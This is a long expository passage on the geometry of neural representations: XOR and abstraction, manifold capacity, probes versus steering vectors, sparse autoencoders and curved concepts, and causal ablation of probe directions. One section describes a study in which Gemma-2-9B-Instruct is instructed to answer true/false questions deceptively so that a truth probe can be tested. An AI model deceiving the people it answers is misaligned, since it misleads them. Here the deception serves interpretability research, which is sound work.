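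There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to label four stimuli "yes" or "no", and a straight line can produce 14 of them. The other two give the red circle and blue triangle one label and the red triangle and blue circle the other. These are the exclusive-or (XOR) of shape and colour and its complement. A line can't produce them because the scores of opposite corners add up to twice the constant term on either diagonal, so the scores on one diagonal can't both be positive while those on the other are both negative.

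Adding a third coordinate equal to c times the product of the first two moves the red circle to (1, 1, c), the blue circle to (1, −1, −c), the red triangle to (−1, 1, −c) and the blue triangle to (−1, −1, c). For any c above 0, the four points then form a tetrahedron instead of a square, and a plane can produce all 16 labellings. The third coordinate alone gives the answer to XOR. If c is only 0.01, the readout needs a weight of 100 on that coordinate to score ±1 on XOR, so a ridge penalty would shrink that weight to nearly zero.

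All the tetrahedra are stretched versions of one another, so unpenalised decoding of the four stimuli can't distinguish c = 0.01 from c = 1. A test of transfer can. Train a readout to tell circles from triangles using only the red stimuli. The difference between the two red vectors is (2, 0, 2c), so the weights are proportional to (1, 0, c). This readout gives the red pair scores of ±(1 + c²). It gives the blue circle

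1 × 1 + c × (−c) = 1 − c²

and the blue triangle −(1 − c²).

| c | Labellings a linear readout can produce | Red circle (trained) | Blue circle (untrained) | Cosine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 14 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 16 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 16 | 3.25 | −1.25 | −0.38 |

The last column gives the cosine of the angle between the circle-minus-triangle difference in red and the same difference in blue. At c = 0.5 the readout still transfers to the blue stimuli. At c = 1 it fails, because all four stimuli are equally far apart and the geometry doesn't group the two circles together. Above c = 1, the readout classifies blue circles as triangles.

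For c between 0 and 1, a population can have both abilities, since a linear readout can produce every labelling and a readout of shape still transfers across colours.

### The geometry of abstraction

Neuroscientists who study "the geometry of abstraction" measure geometry by this kind of transfer. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* explains the method with the same shapes and colours, and calls the accuracy on the untrained colour the cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP). A variable with a high CCGP is said to be in an abstract format.

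Experiments often have eight conditions, and there are 35 ways to divide them into two groups of four. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) applies three measures to every division. The first is the accuracy of an ordinary linear readout. The second, CCGP, is the accuracy of a readout trained on three conditions from each group and tested on the remaining two. The third is the parallelism score, which, like the cosine in the table, measures whether the difference between the groups points the same way for different pairs of conditions. All three would count as geometry in this literature, although the first two are decoding accuracies.

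In *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) found that neurons in both regions, and simulated networks, represented several task variables in an abstract format at once, while a linear readout could still recover many other divisions of the conditions. This corresponds to a c between 0 and 1 in the example. The geometry also changed with events in the task and with the animals' performance.

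Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, study the four-stimulus case mathematically. They call the cosine between the two difference vectors α and show that

α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν),

where ν compares the strength of the XOR component with that of shape. In the example ν is c², which reproduces the last column of the table. When α = 1, changing the shape moves the activation vector in the same direction whatever the colour, as the displacement version of the linear representation hypothesis requires.

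They also derive the error of a probe that trains on red and then has to classify blue. If the noise along the probe's direction has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the error is approximately

Φ(−dα/2σ),

where d is the distance between the average blue circle and the average blue triangle, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. With σ = 0.5, the error in the example is about 2% at c = 0, 9% at c = 0.5 and 50% at c = 1. The formula assumes that the boundary has been re-centred on the blue stimuli, which a probe in real use might not get.

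For a simple linear network, Yang and colleagues work out how α changes during training. It ends at (1 − g)/(1 + g), where g is the square root of ν in the inputs times ν in the targets. If the network has to report only shape and colour, the targets contain no XOR component and α ends at 1. In a deeper network trained on pictures of three-dimensional shapes, α went up and down and levelled off well below 1. Yang and colleagues also prove that applying a common nonlinearity lowers α. Leaving out nonlinear steps improved the transfer of probes in DINOv3, an image model, and Gemma 4, a language model. Whether a probe transfers may therefore depend on whether the researcher recorded activations just before or just after a nonlinear step.

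Animals' representations can also change with learning. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) recorded 376 neurons while two macaques learned an XOR rule from scratch. The monkeys saw a colour and then a shape. They got a reward for blue followed by a square or green followed by a diamond, but not for the other two combinations.

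At first, linear readouts could recover colour, shape and their XOR. During learning, accuracy fell for colour and shape but stayed about the same for XOR. The stimuli also varied in width, which was unrelated to the reward, and average accuracy over all 35 divisions of the stimuli fell too. The first principal component's share of the variance rose from 47% to 58%. When the researchers introduced new stimuli that followed the same rule, old and new stimuli came to be represented along a shared axis in prefrontal activity.

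To interpret the recordings, Wójcik and colleagues simulated a population that responded strongly only to XOR. Readouts of colour and shape performed worse than chance on conditions they hadn't been trained on. When the XOR coordinate dominates, a shape readout trained on one colour mostly learns XOR, whose relation to shape reverses for the other colour (last row of the table).

### How many objects a linear readout can separate

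An object such as a dog produces different activation vectors when seen from different angles and distances. Together these vectors form a cloud or surface, which Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020) call an object manifold in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*. They ask how many such manifolds a layer can hold if a linear readout has to separate them.

Manifold capacity measures how many objects per neuron a linear readout can separate. Suppose N neurons respond to P objects, each randomly labeled "yes" or "no". The readout succeeds if a flat boundary can separate all views of the "yes" objects from all views of the "no" objects. For large N, the chance of success drops sharply from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as P passes a critical value. The manifold capacity is this critical value divided by N.

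The capacity is at most 2, which it reaches when each manifold is a single point. A classical formula explains this limit. For P points in general position and a readout with n adjustable numbers, the number of labellings that a flat boundary can produce is

2 × [C(P−1, 0) + C(P−1, 1) + … + C(P−1, n−1)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The square has four points, and its readout has two weights and a constant. This gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 labellings. The tetrahedron allows one more weight and therefore one more term, for a total of 16. When P is exactly 2n, the formula gives half of all labellings, and in large populations the transition around this point is abrupt.

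With 1,000 neurons, a linear readout can separate about 2,000 single points. If each object consists of 50 unrelated points, the capacity falls to 2/50 objects per neuron, or 40 objects in total. If each object fills an unbounded flat subspace of D dimensions, the capacity is 1/(D + ½), so for D = 10 the readout can separate about 95 objects.

Most real manifolds fall between these cases. To measure their effective size, Cohen and colleagues use anchor points, the points that determine where the boundary lies. Each manifold contributes at most one anchor point for a given labelling of the objects, and a different labelling can give it a different one. The manifold's radius is the spread of its anchor points over many labellings, relative to the distance between manifold centres, and its dimension describes how many directions they spread in. A larger radius or a higher dimension lowers the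 capacity, as do correlations between the centres of different manifolds. The radius and dimension are geometric quantities, but their definitions use the boundary of a linear readout, so they don't reflect any feature of the shape that the boundary never touches.

In AlexNet, an older image-recognition network, the average dimension of the manifolds fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20 in the last feature layer, and the radius fell from above 1.4 to 0.8. Capacity rose, mostly because of the lower dimension. In an untrained copy of the network, capacity hardly improved. Replacing each manifold with a ball of the same radius and dimension left capacity nearly the same. Enlarging the manifolds around their centres lowered capacity, and randomising their centres' positions raised it.

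### Four statistics that predict readout error

Capacity is defined using random labels, but the tasks an animal faces are usually related. In *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*, Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2026) consider stimuli that vary along a few underlying variables, such as an object's size and position. A task divides the space of these variables into two classes, such as large and small objects. The readout's weights are the difference between the two classes' average activation vectors, and a neuron could learn them with a simple rule for changing its synapses.

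Under a Gaussian approximation, they prove that the average error over all such tasks, after p training examples, is

E = (1/π) arctan √[π/(2p r² PR) + 1/f + 1/s − 1].

It depends on four statistics of the activity:

- r, the neural–latent correlation (written c in the original), measures how strongly the neurons' activity varies with the underlying variables.
- PR, the participation ratio, is the effective number of dimensions the activity occupies.
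- f, the signal–signal factorization, is high when independent variables lie along uncorrelated directions with equal variance.
- s, the signal–noise factorization, is high when the noise avoids those directions.

Raising any one of them lowers the error if the others stay the same. The correlation and the dimension appear only in the term divided by p, so their influence fades as the examples accumulate. Poor factorization leaves an error that no amount of training removes. Suppose that population A has a first term of 10/p and a remainder of 0.1, and population B has 40/p and 0.01:

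| Training examples | Error of A | Error of B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% | 35% |
| 100 | 13% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 7% |

Wakhloo and colleagues calculate that the best representation early in learning has fewer dimensions and a higher neural–latent correlation than the best one late in learning.

This result and the macaque study, in which prefrontal activity lost dimensions with learning, seem to conflict because they address different problems. The formula averages over many tasks, each solvable with a flat boundary in the space of the underlying variables. The macaques learned one task, XOR, which no flat boundary in the space of colour and shape can solve. Because they needed only that task's answer, they had little use for the other dimensions.

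The formula predicted readout errors well for recordings from two macaque visual areas, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex. In a network that tracks a mouse's posture, the formula's predictions were slightly off but explained 98.8% of the variance in the true errors.

In a test on a small trained network, each nonlinear step sharply raised the dimension and lowered the correlation, and each linear step did the reverse. The effects of these changes on readout error largely cancelled, so the error barely changed from one step to the next. Measuring only accuracy would have missed the changes in geometry.

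### Probes and displacements

Both camps speak of "the direction" of a feature, but the phrase covers two mathematical objects. A displacement, such as the average activation for circles minus the average for triangles, is a move in activation space, while a probe gives each point in that space a score. Both are stored as a list with one number per unit, but Yao and colleagues argue that they are not interchangeable, because they change in different ways when the coordinates of the activation space change.

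If every activation vector h becomes Ah, a displacement v becomes Av and a probe w becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀw, as before. Suppose A stretches the first coordinate tenfold and leaves the second unchanged, and the probe and displacement both start as (1, 1). The probe becomes (0.1, 1) and the displacement becomes (10, 1). Adding the displacement still raises the probe's score by 2, since 0.1 × 10 + 1 × 1 = 2, but the cosine between the probe and the displacement falls from 1 to about 0.20.

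Comparing a probe with a steering vector by their cosine therefore relies on a choice of distances, and so does steering by adding a probe's weights to the activations. Yao and colleagues point to published work that does both. They also question how Arditi and colleagues argued that a single direction controls whether a model refuses a request. Arditi's team added a difference of averages to the activations at its full length, then used only its direction to remove the component along it. Both interventions worked, but only the first depends on the vector's length, so they test slightly different claims.

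In mathematics, a group action specifies how each transformation in a chosen collection changes an object. Yao and colleagues want researchers to state which transformations they regard as mere redescriptions, because the choice limits what they can claim.

| Transformations that count as redescription | Claims that survive |
| --- | --- |
| Any invertible linear map, plus a shift | How many dimensions the activity spans; whether one subspace contains another |
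| Rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform rescaling | Angles between feature directions; which inputs are nearest neighbours |
| Rotations, reflections and shifts only | Distances; the length of a steering vector; the size of an SAE's reconstruction error |

The ridge penalty belongs in the last row because even uniform rescaling changes the penalty on a given readout. Penalised readouts and distances therefore determine each other, but unpenalised readouts do not determine the distances.

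### Which angles belong to the model

A network's architecture can restrict the choice by making some redescriptions unavoidable. For example, an attention head depends on its queries and keys only through their inner products. Multiplying every query by an invertible matrix and every key by the inverse of that matrix's transpose leaves all the inner products unchanged, so the model produces exactly the same outputs. Anything this operation changes therefore can't be a property of the function the model computes.

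The angle between two keys can change without changing any dot product between a query and a key. For example, the keys (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular. Multiplying the first coordinate of every key by 10 and dividing the first coordinate of every query by 10 preserves the dot products, but the keys become (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine of 0.98. Many current models rotate their queries and keys to mark each token's position. This restricts which changes preserve the dot products, but Yao and colleagues prove that the remaining ones still alter these angles.

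This matters for KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding keys with similar directions. KeyDiff could discard different tokens in two versions of a model that have identical outputs. Yao and colleagues instead propose measuring how much the attention scores would change, on average, if one key replaced another. This quantity is the same in every version.

In the boundary heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku, each character count has its highest inner product with a slightly larger line width. This would still be true after such a change of coordinates, but the reported cosine of nearly 1 might change, because the lengths of the queries and keys can change.

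A language model's layers pass activations to one another through the residual stream. Rescaling queries and keys doesn't change the residual stream, so it doesn't rule out claims about the angles between feature directions there. To show that those angles are meaningful, a researcher still has to explain why the ordinary inner product is the right one for measuring them.

Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a trained network are facts about that network, whatever other versions might exist, but they argue that anyone who wants to draw a more general conclusion has to show that the angles recur across training runs. The circles of weekdays partly meet this requirement, since Engels and colleagues found them in several separately trained models. Any invertible linear map of the plane would preserve the order of the days around the loop, but not necessarily their equal spacing.

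## Whether tools built on straight directions capture curved structure

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) with one direction for each day can rebuild every activation vector on the weekday ring, but a researcher sees seven separate entries in a list of tens of thousands. The angles between the directions still reveal the order of the days, as they do with the weekday probes, but the researcher must first know which seven entries belong together.

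In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) work out what an SAE would have to do to capture a curved shape, then check whether real SAEs do. Most of the team works at Goodfire.

### Activations as sums of points on manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues start from the additive version of the linear representation hypothesis, but replace each feature direction and its strength with a point on a manifold:

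x = m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + …,

where each m lies on a different manifold and only a few of the network's manifolds contribute to any one input. For the sentence "It was freezing on Monday", one term might be a point on the weekday ring and another a point near the cold end of a temperature curve. If every manifold is a ray (a straight line that starts at zero), each term is a fixed direction times a positive strength, and the formula reduces to the linear hypothesis. The researchers chose this model because they can prove things about it, and they don't claim that real networks obey it.

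Bhalla and colleagues define an SAE as capturing a manifold if the same group of at most k dictionary directions reproduces every point on it to within a small error, where k is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the manifold. For a circle, k is two, and for a helix, it is three.

Capture provably follows from three conditions. The dictionary must contain k directions that span exactly the manifold's flat subspace. The SAE must reconstruct points on the manifold with little error. No two directions in the dictionary may be too similar, which means the absolute value of the cosine between any two must be below 1/(2k − 1). The proof compares the SAE's sum for a point with the sum that uses only the k spanning directions. Both sums give nearly the same vector, and when the directions are dissimilar enough, this is possible only if the strengths are nearly the same too.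 The SAE can therefore use directions outside those k only very weakly.

For a circle, the limit on the cosine between two directions is 1/3. Directions that point at neighbouring weekdays have a cosine of 0.62, and at most two directions in the plane of the ring can stay below the limit, so the theorem excludes a dictionary with one direction per day. The theorem shows that capture is possible, but not that training leads to it.

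The proof also relies on an idealised method of choosing the strengths that allows negative values, which a standard SAE does not. Without negative strengths, one horizontal and one vertical direction reach only a quarter of the ring, and covering the whole of a ring centred on zero takes at least three directions.

### Shattering, compact capture and dilution

An SAE that doesn't capture a manifold can still cover it in pieces, as place cells cover a room. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two ways of doing this from compact capture:

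| Regime | Size of the group | Active for any one point | Pairs of directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compact capture | About k | The whole group | Active together |
| Shattering | Much more than k | One direction, or very few | Rarely active together |
| Dilution | Much more than k | Several overlapping directions | Mixed |

Shattering the weekday ring would give each day its own direction. Under dilution, directions for "Monday", "early in the week" and "working day" might all be active on Monday, and a partly different set on Friday.

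To find out which regime training produces, the researchers built artificial data from known manifolds. They used eight shapes, including circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips and helices, in six versions each, and placed all 48 manifolds at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of points from four randomly chosen manifolds, plus a little noise. They trained SAEs with 512 directions on two million of these sums, varying the budget, the number of directions that can be active at once, from 3 to 25. They scored capture as the share of a manifold's contribution that its best few directions could reproduce alone.

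All three regimes appeared. With a small budget, the SAEs scattered each manifold over unrelated directions. With a medium budget, a compact group of directions spanned each manifold, and with a large budget, many redundant directions were active for every point. The capture score peaked at a budget of about 4, while the pattern of joint activity matched the true manifolds best at about 8 to 16. Multiplying the average of 2.6 dimensions per manifold by the four manifolds present at a time gives an estimated budget of about 10. Researchers can't do this calculation for a real model, because they don't know how many manifolds are active or how large they are.

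### SAEs on a real language model

Bhalla and colleagues then studied Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. For each of nine concepts, including colours, temperatures, ages, years and days, they collected texts that varied mainly in that concept. For temperature, they changed the number of degrees in a sentence about the temperature outside. They recorded the activation vector of each text's last token at layer 19. They also trained SAEs of five designs on the same layer, each with 32,768 or 65,536 directions, and analysed only the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations.

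On average, these SAEs diluted the manifolds. As the researchers added directions to a manifold's group, the group kept reproducing more of the manifold, even when the number of directions was well above the manifold's dimension. In most SAEs, some of the directions for years were active for years with the same last digit, while others were active across a decade.

Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a post that accompanies the paper, gives the labels of two directions on the temperature curve, "Cold weather and its effects" and "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments". Each label is accurate for its end of the curve, but neither shows that the model has a scale connecting the two ends.

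A reader could guess the connection between those two labels, but the connection would be harder to guess for the curve of words that rhyme more or less well with "-ore". Suppose one direction is active on "door" and "floor", a second on "car" and "jar", and a third on "wire" and "tire". Someone labelling them by meaning might write "parts of a house", "vehicles and containers" and "hardware". These labels look unrelated because the words are connected by sound.

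Dilution could explain why two SAEs trained on the same activations often learn different directions. If a concept is a manifold, many different sets of pieces cover it equally well. When Bhalla and colleagues compared their SAEs, individual directions matched poorly, but whole sets of directions matched much better in how they described a particular manifold. A readout can still decode the concept by combining all the directions. Interpreting the dictionary one entry at a time is a problem, however, even when reconstruction error is low.

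### Grouping directions by when they are active

One remedy is to find the directions that belong to a manifold and study them together. Engels and colleagues found their weekday circles by grouping similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues object that this can miss a manifold, because the axes of a captured ring are nearly perpendicular and the pieces of a shattered ring may not be similar. They instead group directions by when they are active.

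They use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets and neuroscientists later applied to the joint firing of neurons. Let sᵢ be +1 if direction i is active and −1 if it isn't. The probability of a whole pattern of activity is proportional to

exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ),

where the first sum runs over all pairs. The number hᵢ accounts for how often direction i is active by itself. Jᵢⱼ is positive if directions i and j are active together more often than the rest of the pattern would predict, and negative if they tend to exclude each other.

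If directions for "Monday" and "agenda" are both active in texts about meetings, they will be correlated, but J between them can be zero if a third direction, for meetings, fully accounts for the overlap. An algorithm then looks for clusters of directions linked by large positive or negative values of J. The negative values matter because when a ring is split across several directions, those directions are active on different inputs.

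In a small test with three directions each for colours, days and temperature, the values of J separated the three groups clearly. So did a simpler measure, the probability that one direction is active given that another is. Similarity of direction failed to separate them. When the researchers ran the whole procedure on one of their SAEs, it recovered temperature, colours and political leaning. It also found a manifold they hadn't been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing.

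Engels and colleagues had also tried grouping directions by activity, using a measure of how often two directions overlap, but got no interesting clusters. Grouping by similarity of direction worked for them. Part of the reason may be that an overlap measure ignores directions that take turns being active. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) found that SAE directions that are active together lie close together in space far more than chance would predict, so similarity of direction is at least a useful clue.

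Mutual exclusion is also hard to detect. If two unrelated directions are each active on one token in a thousand, both will be active on about one token in a million by chance, so never seeing them together in a million tokens is weak evidence that they exclude each other. Bhalla and colleagues regard the method as a workaround because directions that belong to several manifolds make the groups less distinct.

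Tools built on directions can still make a shape easier to see. *CLT features sharpen the cyclical day of week manifold* reports preliminary results in which the weekday circle was cleaner in the features of a cross-layer transcoder, a tool similar to an SAE, than in the raw activations.

### Dictionaries of subspaces

Bhalla and colleagues considered another remedy, a dictionary of landmark points instead of directions, with the tool interpolating between nearby landmarks. This fails when several manifolds are active at once, because each landmark then represents a combination, such as a freezing Monday. Since every landmark includes some temperature, none lies on the weekday ring itself.

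*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) uses subspaces instead. A block-sparse featurizer has a dictionary of blocks, each of which is a small group of directions that spans a subspace. The budget limits the number of active blocks, not the number of active directions. The simplest version calculates a block's overall strength as

√(z₁² + z₂² + … + z_g²),

where the z's are the strengths of its g directions. It keeps the strongest blocks and sets the rest to zero. Inside an active block, every direction can be used at no extra cost, so a ring takes up one block wherever on the ring the point is.

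The researchers tested three versions, and all of them described activations more compactly than tools based on directions. They measured this by minimum description length, which is roughly the number of bits needed to describe the data using the dictionary. The saving can come from grouping directions into fixed blocks. By a rough calculation, picking any four directions out of 32,768 takes about 55 bits, while picking one fixed block of four takes 13.

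In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun compare the block method with a standard SAE on artificial manifolds. The block method recovered the shapes far better, even when the researchers compared one block of g directions with the SAE's best g directions. They also report that removing the step that turns negative strengths into zero was important in all three versions. This is expected if two directions with positive strengths can reach only a quarter of a ring.

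In DINOv3, an image model, one block was active on arches, and position within the block changed smoothly from the bottom of the arch to the top, in both viaducts and church arcades. Another block tracked position along the hand, from the wrist to the fingertips. In Stable Diffusion XL, which generates images from text, the researchers moved step by step through a block for pretzels and generated pretzels with different twists.

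They also returned to a well-known case in InceptionV1, an older image-recognition network. Earlier researchers had found neurons that each detect curves at one orientation, and later found SAE directions for orientations that no neuron detected. The block method put all the orientations into one subspace. As a curve rotated, some components of the block repeated every 360° and others every 180°, like the slow and fast waves that Karkada and colleagues derived for the months. The components that repeat every 180° explain why some neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned upside down.

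To estimate how many dimensions concepts need, Fel and colleagues calculated the stable rank of each block, which is the total variance of its activity divided by the variance along its strongest direction. A block that varies equally in two directions has a stable rank of 2, while one with variances of 4, 1 and 1 along three directions has a stable rank of 1.5. Each block in DINOv3 had 16 dimensions available, but across 32,000 concepts the stable rank was typically between 2 and 4 and rarely higher. The researchers find this unsurprising because images are projections of a three-dimensional world.

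This is the largest survey of the question described so far, and it is good evidence that single directions are too narrow a unit for this model. It is weaker evidence for curvature, because a circle and a filled disc both have a stable rank of 2, and Fel and colleagues describe the activity in most blocks as dense, connected clouds. The method may also put two separate concepts into one block if they often occur together, because representing both then doesn't require activating a second block. Engels and colleagues' test for whether a feature splits into independent parts would be a useful check.

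### Reading a function with a family of probes

Yocum, Allen and colleagues, in *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*, keep the linear probe but use many of them together. An ordinary probe for temperature returns one number. A model might instead represent a function, such as the probability of every possible temperature, and Yocum and colleagues call this a feature field. To read it, a linear field probe has a weight vector Ψ(μ) for every value μ. The activation vector x then gives each μ the score

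f(μ) = x · Ψ(μ).

Yocum and colleagues prove that the shape formed by the weight vectors determines which functions the probe can read. If the weight vectors lie on a straight line, Ψ(μ) = a + μb, the score is x · a + μ(x · b). Plotted against μ, this is a straight line for any x, so the probe could never return a peak at 20 degrees. If the weight vectors run around a circle, the score is a smooth wave with one broad peak. A sharper peak needs a curve that winds through more dimensions. Linear readout is therefore compatible with curved shapes here, since the readout can pick out a value only because its weight vectors curve.

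### A model's estimate of a normal distribution

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati and colleagues applied this method to Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model. They gave it long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number closely matched the distribution. The researchers call this prediction the model's belief, and it has two parameters, the mean and the standard deviation.

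When the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activation vectors formed a curve. Varying the standard deviation from 20 to 200 with the mean at 500 gave a second curve, at right angles to the first. Probes for nine values of the mean were 87% accurate at the first layer and 99% at the last. The probes' weight vectors changed smoothly with the mean, and the researchers could estimate the vector for a mean of 350 by blending the vectors for other means.

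However, the probes transferred only to nearby values. A probe trained to distinguish means of 300 and 350 did worse on pairs further along the curve. Sarfati and colleagues take this as a sign of curvature, although the threshold matters too. A probe whose threshold stays between 300 and 350 would put 400 and 450 on the same side even if all the means lay on a straight line.

The steering experiment tests the curve more directly. To move the predicted mean from 300 to 500, the researchers added half the difference between the average activation vectors for 700 and 300. The mean reached 500, but the standard deviation rose well above 100. When they instead moved the activations along a smooth curve through the average vectors for intermediate means, the standard deviation stayed close to 100. Steering with the probes' weight vectors gave a similar result. Using a single fixed direction widened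 the distribution, while following the family of weight vectors kept the width steady for means between 300 and 500.

This failure of straight-line steering isn't inevitable. The log odds of two tokens depend linearly on the last layer's activations, apart from a rescaling step, so the log odds at the midpoint between two activation vectors are the average of those at the ends. For normal distributions with means of 300 and 700 and the same standard deviation, averaging the log odds gives exactly a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and that standard deviation. The straight line would therefore have worked if the model's log odds had followed the normal distribution exactly. The extra width probably comes from numbers far from the mean, where the true probabilities are so small that training does little to correct the model's errors.

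A wider distribution may also be natural for the model. When the numbers in the list switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the predicted standard deviation rose and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. So the model leaves the curve for a standard deviation of 100 on its own when the evidence changes.

Sarfati and colleagues also tried to predict the activation vector for any combination of mean and standard deviation by adding the effect of each, but the predictions didn't match the measured averages. This is a problem for a simple sum of manifolds as well as for a sum of directions, because the two parameters seem to form one surface that doesn't split into two curves.

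An independent reproduction, *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them*, confirmed most of these results, including the shape of the curves, the local transfer and the advantage of steering along the curve. It also found that adding the two effects works near the starting point but gets worse further away. The main exception was probe blending, where the blended weight vectors were much less similar to the trained ones than the original paper reports, even with the original code.

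Sarfati and colleagues also reported that the family of probes spans more dimensions in later layers, then fewer in the last one. In the reproduction, a different training algorithm produced probes that spanned few dimensions in every layer. The original pattern therefore came at least partly from how the researchers fitted the probes.

### How common curved concepts are

Bhalla and colleagues describe manifolds as ubiquitous in language models, but their nine examples can't be used to estimate how common manifolds are, because the researchers chose concepts that vary continuously and wrote or collected texts to bring out the variation. They classify the manifolds for temperature, age, formality and sentence length as lines. These lines may bend, but concepts that vary along one scale between two ends are the easiest for a single direction to approximate.

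Engels and colleagues searched without choosing the concepts first and found much less. Of about 2,000 clusters of SAE directions in Mistral 7B, only those for the days of the week and the months looked clearly interesting. They judged the clusters by eye from two-dimensional plots, so they could have missed shapes that need more dimensions or have no obvious meaning to a person. They also clustered by similarity of direction, which can miss manifolds that clustering by activity finds. Their result counts against the idea that one can find curves wherever one looks, though it doesn't show that curves are rare.

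The two sides also differ on what counts as capturing a manifold. The subspace version of the linear hypothesis already allows for any manifold that lies in a few flat dimensions, as the weekday ring does. Bhalla and colleagues' definition of capture requires only that a few directions span the manifold, so a circle and a filled disc both meet it. The flat subspace leaves out how the strengths along those directions constrain each other. On a ring of radius 1, the squares of the two coordinates always add up to 1, and a tool that lets the coordinates vary freely will allow combinations that the network never produces.

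A convincing estimate of how common curved concepts are would start from a random sample of blocks or groups of directions. For each one, a researcher could test whether a curved surface predicts new activation vectors better than a flat subspace does. Running the same test on artificial activations, made only of straight feature directions with the same correlations, would show how often it detects curvature that isn't there. Curved concepts would be rare if 60 of 1,000 groups passed in the real model and 50 passed in the artificial data, but they would be the norm if 600 passed in the real model.

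The estimate would still depend on whether one counts concepts or dictionary entries. Suppose a model had 100 curved concepts and an SAE spread each over 50 directions. In a dictionary of 32,768 entries, about 15% would be pieces of a curve, and a researcher who read them one at a time would count 5,000 separate concepts.

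## Whether networks use what is decoded, and whether they use its shape

A sparse autoencoder could correctly describe every curve in a language model's activations, and a probe could decode information from them without error, even if the model's output depended on neither the curves nor the decoded information. To test for causal use, researchers have to change the activations while the model runs and see whether the output changes.

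Ablation removes part of an activation vector, such as its component along one direction. Patching replaces part of the vector with the corresponding part from a different input, and steering moves the vector towards a chosen target. If such a change affects the output more than a random change of the same size does, the output depends on something in the altered part. If the output doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may also hold the same information in another direction.

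### Removing a truth direction

By the decoder's dictum, if a probe can tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations, that is strong evidence that the model represents truth. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested a published probe of this kind in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google. They showed the model statements about subjects such as cities, inventors and chemical symbols, and instructed it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. The probe gave a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one 98% of the time.

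Removing the probe's direction from the activations at layer 20 flipped 18% of the answers, so the answers depend on it to some extent. The researchers then used an SAE with 16,384 directions to look for the parts of the probe's direction responsible for this effect. They ranked the SAE directions by how closely each one aligns with the probe, and separately by how strongly a small change in its activity affects the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 2 directions were in the top 16 of both rankings and only 22 were in the top 200 of both, which is more than chance would give but still a small minority.

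They removed sets of 16 directions and measured how many answers flipped and how far the probe's own score moved:

| Directions removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Near the top of both rankings ("shared") | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Strongest predicted effect on the answer | 5.4% | 0.06 |
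| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

With 54 shared directions, 27% of the answers flipped, compared with about 6% for directions that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for random ones.

Alignment is a poor guide because it doesn't account for how active a direction is. The probe's score is roughly the sum of f × (w · d) over all the SAE's directions, where w is the probe's weight vector, d is a direction and f is its strength for the current input. A direction with w · d = 0.5 and a typical strength of 0.1 contributes 0.05 to the score, while one with w · d = 0.1 and a strength of 10 contributes 1. When the researchers chose 16 directions by their contribution, removing them flipped almost as many answers as removing the whole probe direction.

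The paper's title therefore overstates its results. The probe found a direction that affects the answers, but its weights alone poorly predicted which SAE directions carry the effect. The advantage of the shared directions was also smaller in a stricter test, in which Tiwari and colleagues ranked the directions on half of the statements and removed them on the other half. Removing the shared directions flipped 12% of the answers, compared with 8.5% for the probe-only ones. All these figures come from one layer of one model.

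Removing the shared directions didn't make the model honest either. It just made the model say "False" more often. Of 800 answers, 90 flipped, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and the proportion of factually correct answers fell from 40% to 33%.

A probe's weights can be a poor guide to which directions matter, because similarly accurate probes can give their largest weights to quite different directions. The same study also used logistic regression to fit a yes/no readout, and its training accuracy was at least 98% however strongly the researchers penalised large weights. But only about 4 of the 30 SAE directions with the largest weights under the strongest penalty were also in the top 30 with no penalty.

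Indirect evidence also suggests that training acts on the directions probes find. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, followed two small Pythia models through training with probes for 12 properties, such as parts of speech. They measured how sensitive the model's prediction error was to changes within each probe's subspace. This sensitivity first peaked before the steepest rise in probe accuracy for 11 of the 12 properties in one model and 9 in the other. The directions seem to matter for prediction before a probe can decode the properties well, but the study measured gradients and did not intervene on the activations.

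### Relations in technical drawings

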